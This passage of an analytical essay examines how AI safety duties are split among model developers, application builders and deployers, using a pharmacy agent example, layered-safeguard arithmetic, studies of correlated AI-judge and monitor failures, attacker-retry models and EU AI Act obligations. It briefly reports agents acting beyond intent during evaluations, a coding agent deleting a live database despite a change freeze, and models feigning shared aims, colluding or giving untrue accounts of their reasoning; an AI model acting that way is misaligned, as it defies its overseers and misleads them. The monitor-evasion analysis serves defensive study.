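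This is the main example of harm that began before deployment. The victim was another company, and no customer had put the agents to work. Under the coding rules that Allmendinger and colleagues use, a company that tests its own system before release is both its provider and its deployer, so OpenAI would fill both roles. OpenAI decided what the agents should do and how to contain them. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but there was no pharmacy or application builder to add another safeguard. A duty that began only when OpenAI released a product would have come too late.

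The problem also arises at organisations that test other companies' models. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's July incident as one of several across the sector in which agents took actions during evaluations that their operators had not intended. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Many supporters of shared responsibility want independent testing as a safeguard, but it can endanger outsiders if the testers do not contain the model.

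The premise that many harms arise in deployment remains true, because a handful of incidents in one summer is few compared with the thousands recorded after release. But the summer's incidents do weaken any argument that development needs little attention because of the 2 percent figure. Most recorded incidents date from years when models could not work alone for days or break out of a test. The pre-deployment share could rise as more agents gain those abilities, although better containment could keep it low.

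AISI's incident would probably not raise that share in a collection like the one Allmendinger and colleagues built, because they include only incidents that caused actual harm, and AISI found none.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Better evidence would come from investigating incidents the way accident investigators study plane crashes. An independent body could take a random sample of incidents, add extra cases of severe harm and obtain records from every organisation involved. For each incident, investigators would establish when the cause entered the system, when the harm began and who could have discovered the fault in between. They could then run the tests available at the time on the model version that was in use.

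If tests before release could have exposed the faults behind most serious harms, the case for placing the main duty on developers would be much stronger. If a sound model became dangerous only after a builder or deployer set it up badly, the evidence would favour defences closer to use. Supporters of shared responsibility would need to find many cases in which two parties each had a realistic chance of preventing the harm and the second could have caught what the first missed.

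Besides records of incidents, the study would need developers to disclose how many dangerous faults they found and fixed before release. Otherwise it would include only the faults they missed. Investigators would also need to know how widely people used each system, because ten wrong doses in a thousand conversations are far more worrying than ten in a billion. To study evaluation awareness, they would need to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real tasks, including how often it identified the situation as a possible test in each.

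Regulators are better placed than academics to collect much of this. The EU authorities that receive reports of serious incidents could ask companies when the cause arose and which earlier checks had tested for it. Companies would also have to keep the evidence needed to answer. If the developer has replaced its hosted model and deleted the old version by the time the pharmacy's customer reports her illness, nobody can check whether a better test would have caught the answer.

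## Whether safeguards held by different parties fail together

A second safeguard is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. If the developer, the application builder and the pharmacy all overlook the same dangerous answers, dividing the work among them adds expense but little protection.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose four safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous events, and their misses are statistically independent. The chance that all four miss the same event is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 percent. Together they stop 99.99 percent of dangerous events, so no single safeguard has to be that reliable.

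In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same underlying reason. A standard way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model:

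chance that all layers fail ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)^n

Here q is the chance that one safeguard misses a dangerous event, n is the number of safeguards, and b is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause common to all the safeguards. The first term is the chance that the common cause makes every safeguard fail. The second is the chance that the remaining, separate failures coincide.

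With q = 0.1, n = 4 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.00007. Roughly 1 percent of dangerous events get through, a hundred times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. The table shows how many out of a million dangerous events get through when each safeguard misses 10 percent.

| Number of safeguards | Independent | 1% of failures have a common cause | 10% of failures have a common cause |
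|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,801 | 18,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,970 | 10,729 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,096 | 10,066 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,010 | 10,006 |

When 10 percent of failures have a cause common to every layer, adding a fifth layer stops only 60 more events in a million. Extra layers cannot reduce these common-cause failures, because the shared cause defeats every layer at once. Three safeguards that rarely fail for the same reason stop more events than any number of safeguards that share 10 percent of their failures.

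*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of b as 1 to 10 percent for well-designed backup equipment, and more when the parts share an environment, a design or maintenance. Those values come from hardware and may not hold for language models. The 10 percent miss rate may also be too low. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation, the dedicated filter Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma, another dedicated filter, missed 50.2 percent, though some of those items may have been of kinds the filters weren't designed to catch.

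The beta-factor model is crude because it treats a common cause as defeating every layer or none. Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any part, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives the mathematics for two parties, one that makes an error and one that should catch it. The chance that an error escapes both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from case to case.

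The same reasoning applies to multiple safeguards. Suppose 90 percent of dangerous events are easy to spot, and each safeguard misses 5 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard to spot, and each safeguard misses 55 percent of those. Each safeguard still misses 10 percent of events overall, but all four miss the same event about 0.9 percent of the time, almost as often as in the beta-factor example. Nearly all of these events are hard cases. A fifth safeguard helps more here than in the beta-factor example, cutting the figure to about 0.5 percent. Whether to add a safeguard therefore depends on why the existing ones fail together.

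### Programs written apart

By the 1980s, some engineers relied on the idea that people who work separately make different mistakes. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

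Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to gaps in the programmers' understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form a 180-degree angle. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so using programmers from separate institutions did not prevent these faults.

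Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs from different agent systems and in different programming languages also failed together.

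Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had three programs vote, the average fell from 387 failures in a million to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but not those that many programs shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among the programs delivered 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when every program came from the same model. They also inspected the code by hand and found that failures that looked different often had the same root cause.

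These experiments are strong evidence that programs written separately can still make the same mistakes. They are weaker evidence about how a chain of safeguards would perform, because a vote among three programs fails when two are wrong, while a chain fails only when every layer misses the problem. The programs in each experiment were also all written to do the same job, whereas a pharmacist and a software filter do different ones.

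### Seven techniques and seven weaknesses

Developers combine safety techniques within a single model. Dung and Mai examined how far those techniques share weaknesses by comparing seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods overlapped almost completely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. A variant uses another AI as the rater, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

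- AI abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The AI-rater and weak-to-strong methods had a sixth weakness, because the AI systems involved might collude. Cost was the only weakness that none of the three methods had. They are cheap and make products better, so developers have little reason to skip them.

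Other techniques had different weaknesses. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as honesty, was vulnerable to two of the seven conditions. One was early deception. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, might expose such deception, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two techniques. But every technique except Scientist AI could fail if good behaviour did not carry over to new situations. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future.

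Dung and Mai reasoned from published research about what might go wrong, and they call the results highly exploratory. They did not run the techniques side by side or count failures, so b cannot be estimated from their table. Two techniques with the same weakness on paper may fail on different occasions. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. They write that systems built by iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks the technique as safe from both.

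All seven are techniques for building or training a model. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and governance, which they consider promising layers because they work so differently. This gives some support to safeguards outside training, though a developer that hosts its own model could run many of these too.

### Three companies and one model

Suppose the application builder in the pharmacy example checks each reply by sending it to a second copy of the model that wrote it and asking, "Is this safe?" The pharmacist is busy, so he pastes doubtful replies into an office assistant that another firm has built on the same developer's model. Three companies each have a safeguard, but one gap in the model's medical knowledge could affect all three.

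Ghanem argues that the usual tests of independence miss shared blind spots. Under a widely used engineering standard, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from whoever built the system. Two organisations can meet all three conditions but license the same model, and so have the same blind spots. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured joint failure when AI is used to build, defend and test the same software, and he treats his claim about it as a hypothesis.

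Buying a model from a different developer only partly reduces shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had errors that matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

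Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, all 20 would have rejected fewer than 1 percent of applicants. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, all 20 rejected about 20 percent. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the applicants suited the job badly. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have had a much smaller chance of an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

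*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the closest measurement of layered safeguards. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A safeguard should block 560 of them. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
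|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the AI judge failed almost independently, but the two AI judges failed together nearly five times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Putting the judges' figures into the beta-factor formula gives a b of about 0.46, far above the values typical of good hardware. Yang estimates that difficult cases account for 32 to 62 percent of the link between the judges, depending on the method, and cannot tell whether the rest comes from something the models share. A judge from a third company showed the same pattern.

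Yang's results also suggest that a safeguard shouldn't be chosen only by its individual score. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own misses by 20 percent but caught nothing that three AI judges together had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself, yet caught a few that the judges had missed. However, the agents and judges faced fixed test cases, with no attacker trying to get past them.

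A different model can still be worth using as a reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the model that had done the work found 42.7 percent of them, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7 percent. The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by it did about as well as the mixed pair.

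A builder could measure the overlap in its own product. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the system's errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. For example, the builder might give its filter 200 wrong answers from the agent and 200 from a pharmacist. If the filter missed 60 of the agent's errors and 20 of the pharmacist's, the ratio would be 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a lower ratio would mean the filter was better at catching the agent's errors than the pharmacist's. The builder would need to repeat the test after every model update.

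Safeguards can fail together even when they don't share a model. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that filters trained mainly on English may all miss the same harmful message in Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. In the paracetamol case, the common cause is missing information. The developer's accuracy tests, the builder's filter and a pharmacist who reads only the screen would all pass the answer, because each checks it against the packet and none has information about the cold remedy. Showing the pharmacist the customer's past orders would help, but replacing the model behind any of these safeguards would not.

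This partly supports each of the three camps. If most joint failures come from one model, adding checks downstream does little, while a developer that halves those failures at their source nearly halves the dangerous events that get through across all deployments. That supports placing a heavy duty on developers. If the safeguards fail together because they lack information that only the pharmacy has, improving the model will not solve the problem, and the best remedy is near the point of use. Sharing responsibility adds most when the parties bring different information or methods rather than repeating the same check.

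### Safeguards of a different kind

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, recommends that protective systems measure different things or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a safeguard that does not depend on a language model judging correctly.

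Some safeguards don't require the agent to notice its own mistake. If the payment system rejects any refund above £50, the limit applies whether the agent has misunderstood a complaint or a customer has lied to it. The pharmacy could also have an ordinary database compare the ingredients of a customer's orders and flag any two products that contain paracetamol, or it could keep certain medicines in a locked cabinet that only a member of staff can open.

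A backup can also work when an instruction to an agent fails. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a saved copy. The agent's supplier then separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Ghanem would let agents take actions without approval if people can reverse them quickly, within limits that a named person sets in advance.

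Fixed rules have limited coverage. Yang's rule layer missed 6 percent of dangerous actions in a collection its makers had used to fill gaps in the rules, but 53 percent in a set from a less familiar field. The paracetamol check would miss a cold remedy the customer had bought at a supermarket. Even so, adding fixed rules can help more than adding another AI judge. Across four combinations of three judges, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had failed to stop, while a fourth judge caught 22. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a catch, the rules added 31 and a fourth judge added 21.

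Safeguards that look different can still share a part. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for risk analysts describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where one set of pumps ran on electric motors and another on steam turbines so that a single fault would not stop both. The seals around the moving parts failed in both kinds. The NRC notes that equipment from different manufacturers can have the same design, and that equipment with different designs often has the same maintenance and surroundings. Similarly, a refund limit and an AI filter can fail together if one employee at the application builder can switch off both while fixing a fault.

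### The person who checks

Human review seems to be the clearest example of a different kind of safeguard. A pharmacist learned about medicines in lectures and by working in a pharmacy, so he should not have a language model's blind spots. Ghanem agrees that people and models probably fail in different ways, but warns that the way an organisation sets up a reviewer's job can remove this independence.

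In one experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. They had read the assistant's suggestions and adopted its assumptions. Other research found automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in experts as well as beginners. Training did little to prevent it, but people's attention recovered when the machine's reliability varied. In a third line of research, people relied on the machine less when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer.

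Most of this research dates from before 2025, when AI systems made more obvious mistakes. It gives no miss rate for a pharmacist who checks a current model's advice, so anyone who enters 10 percent for the human layer is guessing. This gap mattered in Yang's experiment, where one of the AI judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of deciding. Yang had no data on what that person would have done, and counting the referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions.

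A reviewer's added protection depends on how often he catches the errors that earlier layers have let through. Suppose automated checks miss 1 percent of dangerous answers. A pharmacist who catches 90 percent of those would reduce the total to 0.1 percent. But these answers have already passed several checks, so they probably look more plausible than most errors. If he catches only 40 percent of them, 0.6 percent of all dangerous answers get through. The pharmacy would overestimate its protection if it judged him by his record on obvious mistakes.

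Based on the experiments, Ghanem advises that reviewers write down their own view first, practise without the machine, and regularly encounter planted errors. The pharmacy could, for example, show the pharmacist the customer's question and her past orders before showing him the agent's reply. Planted errors would also let the pharmacy make its own estimate of how often he misses errors. These steps take time, which a pharmacy that bought the agent to save on staff may be unwilling to spend.

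### Attackers who try again

The customer with a cold asks her question once. An attacker can keep trying until something works, which changes the arithmetic. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance of at least one success as:

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Here p is the chance that one defence fails, n is the number of defences and N is the number of attempts. With four defences that each fail 10 percent of the time, attackers have a 9.5 percent chance of getting through in 1,000 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 10,000. Adding a fifth defence lowers the chance for 10,000 attempts back to 9.5 percent. Each extra defence offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, and Lohn concludes that defenders can withstand enormous growth in the number of attacks by adding a few good defences.

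That conclusion depends on the defences failing independently, which Lohn assumes. If a common cause lets 1 percent of attempts through all four layers, as in the earlier example, 100 attempts give the attackers a 64 percent chance of success. A fifth layer with the same weakness reduces that only to 63 percent. Both calculations also assume that attempts differ enough for each to have its own chance of success. A thousand copies of the same attack usually all fail or all succeed, but Lohn expects AI to make varied attacks much cheaper.

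Attackers may also learn. In another version of the model, an attacker who has beaten a defence once can beat it every time, and moves on to the next. On average, he fails n(1 − p)/p times before he has beaten all n defences. For four defences that each fail 10 percent of the time, that is 36 failed attempts. An attacker who had to beat all four in a single attempt would need about 10,000 tries.

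Detection then matters as much as the strength of the defences. If the defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each failed attempt, the attacker has about a 16 percent chance of making all 36 unnoticed. If the defenders' chance is 10 percent, the attacker's falls to about 2 percent. Lohn calculates that 15 defences, each taking an average of 20 attempts to break, could hold off 100,000 separate attackers with less than a 5 percent chance of a breach, provided the defenders noticed 5 percent of attempts and repaired every broken defence after each discovery.

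In a value chain, those repairs may depend on the pharmacy reporting the attack to the builder. Lohn's model also leaves out attackers who share what they learn, so it may understate the danger when many products run on the same AI model.

A shared model helps an attacker who learns as he goes within a single product too. Suppose three of the product's four safeguards run on the same model, and a method that beats one beats all three. The attacker then faces two obstacles instead of four, and makes an average of 18 failed attempts instead of 36. If each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected, his chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 16 to 40 percent.

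## Whether deployers have the knowledge and means to carry a share

A pharmacy can report an attack only if it notices one, and it can check an agent's advice only if it knows what mistakes to look for. A legal duty to monitor the agent does not give the pharmacy that knowledge. The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to divide duties along the value chain, so it is a good test of whether a deployer would get what it needs to carry out its share.

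### What the Act requires of each party

The Act's most demanding rules cover only "high-risk" systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system can qualify either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, or because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, recruitment and the justice system. An agent that looks up orders and arranges refunds probably meets neither test. But if the application builder intended it to give customers personal dose advice, regulators might treat it as a medical device, which could make it high-risk.

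Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also give builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations, although developers can protect trade secrets. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for builders unless the model poses a systemic risk.

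Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, identify and reduce large-scale dangers, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers are expected under the code to test a model as part of an agent that uses tools and works over time, and to hold back a release if the risk is unacceptable.

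The builder of a high-risk system has the most obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, make the system record events automatically and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and write instructions for the deployer. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the builder must put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before selling it.

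The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists a deployer's duties when using a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the builder's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". If it has reason to think even correct use may be dangerous, it must suspend use of the system and alert the builder or distributor and the authorities.

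Several of these duties depend on the quality of the builder's work. The pharmacy would use the builder's instructions to monitor the agent. If those instructions leave out the fact that the agent has no access to past orders, the pharmacy could follow them perfectly and still miss the doubled paracetamol, and its safeguard would fail for the same reason as the builder's.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

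A deployer can also take on all the builder's duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the builder sold the agent to handle orders and refunds, and the pharmacy then changed the settings so that the agent answered medical questions. If that made the agent high-risk, the pharmacy would become its provider and would need a conformity assessment, which a shop with two pharmacists and no programmer could hardly manage alone.

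A July 2026 amendment sets out the help the original builder would owe, including sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the builder owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects a firm that never wanted its refund agent to give medical advice, but it also leaves the pharmacy with a provider's duties and no right to the builder's help.

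Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a disclaimer in the terms of service will not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A builder that advertised its agent to pharmacies with examples of dose questions would therefore have trouble claiming that it had ruled out such questions.

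### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law's aims as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged problems in implementation. Deployers' duties will start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page.

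| Party | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Documentation for regulators and builders, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| Builders and deployers generally | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI, and transparency towards the public in certain cases | In force |
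| Builder of a high-risk system | Risk management, testing, logs, instructions, conformity assessment | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following instructions, oversight, monitoring, logs, incident reports | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 (Angene, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, 2026). They include making sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, so the duties probably cover the pharmacy's agent. The amendment also reworded the staff duty. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

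For at least another year, the Act will be closer to the developer-first view in practice than it is on paper. Nobody can yet measure how well deployers comply with Article 26. The available evidence concerns whether they have the information, staff and access they would need to comply.

### Warnings down the chain and incidents back up

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to inform the builder, and the builder of a high-risk system must inform the deployer through the instructions. Article 53 does not require the developer to inform the deployer directly, so the pharmacy would learn about the model's weaknesses only if the builder disclosed them.

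Article 25 also requires the builder of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with each supplier, specifying the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that this works poorly in long chains. A builder may buy one company's agent platform, which runs on a second company's model and uses a third company's search service. The builder may not know who all these companies are, and the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service.

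Schnurr proposes that each supplier use its existing contracts to collect information from its own supplier and pass it on. He also recommends that suppliers announce changes without being asked, because customers can't ask about updates they don't know about. This is more practical than separate agreements with every company, but it depends on every supplier passing the information on. If three companies in a row each passed on 80 percent of the relevant warnings, only about half would get through all three. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 specifies little about what suppliers further up the chain owe one another.

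He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder about the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses if they do so clearly and sincerely. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for a few sensitive systems would spread to much of the digital economy. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included his paper. They bear no responsibility for its contents, but a narrower duty would suit large suppliers.

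The agreement requirement exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so the developer of a free model still has to reach an agreement with the builder. But a builder that downloaded the model has probably had no contact with anyone who could sign one.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the builder, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The builder must report the incident to the authorities and investigate it. Article 26 does not require the deployer to tell the model's developer, which may be the only company able to correct the fault in other products.

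The investigation can stall at the same point. Schnurr notes that the Act's incident rules require builders to cooperate with the authorities but do not require the same of their suppliers, whose help depends on the written agreement. Gardhouse and colleagues add that builders do not specifically have to report what they find when they investigate. They also expect companies to struggle to show that an agent's model caused a harm, since the cause may be how the model, its tools and its settings worked together. Companies have disclosed few AI incidents in their own filings, so regulators cannot assume that those filings will make up for missing reports.

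### What changes when the system is an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues analysed how the Act applies to AI agents and concluded that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between developers and deployers. A deployer may also lack the technical means to monitor and override the agent it is supposed to supervise. The companies that make an agent's tools may fall outside the Act's main categories.

In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The first version lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A deployer may therefore learn little from a supplier's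 successful trial about what will happen among its own customers, and has to run its own trial.

Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that software suppliers have, in some settings, pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control. Their evidence comes from a 2023 White House cybersecurity strategy and concerns ordinary American software, so it does not show how often agent makers do the same. But the same thing could easily happen with agents. A builder could write "a qualified person must check all medical answers" in its instructions and provide no setting that holds an answer back until someone has checked it.

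They propose pooling the information that companies already submit under the Act, perhaps at the EU's AI Office. That would let someone notice that the same fault had appeared in forty pharmacies. The office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, from research policy to enforcement, so it might struggle to analyse such reports quickly.

### Explaining a decision without the evidence

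A deployer may have to explain a result as well as supervise the system that produced it. The Act will give people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. In November 2026, Jankov and Piernot argued in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that deployers often lack the evidence to give one.

Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the full instructions, the retrieved documents or the settings that shaped the result. The supplier may also have replaced the model since. Jankov and Piernot give the example of a system tested in spring that behaves differently by autumn, when nobody can establish which configuration produced a disputed answer.

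The pharmacy's log might contain the customer's question and the agent's reply, but it would not show whether the agent had tried to look up her past orders or whether the developer had updated the model that morning. Even the builder might not know, because, as Schnurr observes, companies that reach a model through an online connection typically have no access to the provider's logs. The rule on keeping logs does not help, because it requires a deployer to keep only the logs under its control.

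Asking the agent for its reasons is no substitute. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning that may not be true. The pharmacy could pass this explanation on in good faith and mislead the customer.

Jankov and Piernot describe a common problem but don't measure how common it is. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the builder's side in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions a builder could answer. They examined a hypothetical system that used another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They concluded that the builder may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove compliance, and that the deployer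 may then struggle to oversee the system. If a builder with a bank's resources could face this problem, a small pharmacy supplier probably would too.

### What agent makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best count of what suppliers publish, and it shows that they disclose far less about how they keep their agents safe than about what the agents do. The researchers selected 30 widely used or commercially important agents, 13 of them for business tasks, and searched for 45 kinds of information about each. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56 percent), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8 percent).

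Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. For the others, the model's developer may have tested the model thoroughly, but those tests do not cover the tools and permissions that the agent maker added. Before publication, the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23 percent replied, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

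The index measures only public information, and a paying customer might receive more under a confidentiality agreement. It also covers only general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025, so it would leave out an agent made for pharmacies. Even so, it shows that a business comparing these products could not tell which is safest from what their makers publish, and would have to ask them for more information.

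There is much less evidence on what companies do with such systems. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about requirements engineering, the work of specifying what software must do. Most of their organisations were at an early stage of preparing for the Act and relied on manual checklists, and only a few had policies that they fully applied and continuously monitored. Nearly half the respondents spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory obligations. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), people in industry said that it was unclear who was responsible for AI governance inside companies, and that companies relied on suppliers' claims of compliance, which were often unverified. Many firms dealt with risks only after something had gone wrong.

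These small samples include firms that build AI as well as firms that use it, so they cannot show what share of deployers monitor their systems properly. They do suggest that missing information is only part of the problem, since a company that received all the documents it wanted would still need someone with the time to read them.

### What the pharmacy would need

If the pharmacy's agent counted as high-risk and the postponed rules were in force, the pharmacy would need other companies' help to meet most of its duties.

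| The pharmacy's duty | What it needs from upstream | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | A clear statement of whether the agent may answer dose questions and which records it can consult | Builder |
| Have a competent person oversee it | Examples of its typical mistakes, and a setting that holds risky answers for review | Builder, using the developer's list of known weaknesses |
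| Monitor it | Error rates from tests on pharmacy questions, and notice before the model changes | Builder and developer |
| Keep logs | The model version, instructions and retrieved records behind each answer | Builder, and whoever hosts the model |
| Report incidents | A contact who responds quickly, and news of similar cases elsewhere | Builder |

The pharmacy can supply the rest itself. It can put a trained pharmacist in charge, with enough time and authority to reject the agent's answers, and it can switch the agent off after a bad one. It can also test the agent before customers use it, by asking 50 questions while posing as a customer who has already bought a cold remedy. The pharmacy doesn't need to know how the model works to run this test, which would probably have exposed the paracetamol problem.

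So the objection that deployers know too little applies much more to some duties than to others. A pharmacy can reasonably be held responsible for its staffing, its own trials and its decision to let the agent discuss medicines, but not for a change in the model that nobody announced. A law that required it to "manage the risks of the system" would make it responsible for all of these, whereas Article 26 mostly limits deployers' duties to how they use the system. The weakness of Article 26 is that it gives deployers no direct right to get from the developer the information they need to use the system carefully.

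### Asking for it by contract

Supporters of a duty on deployers can reply that the pharmacy, as a customer, can demand everything in the table before it signs and buy from a competitor if the builder refuses.

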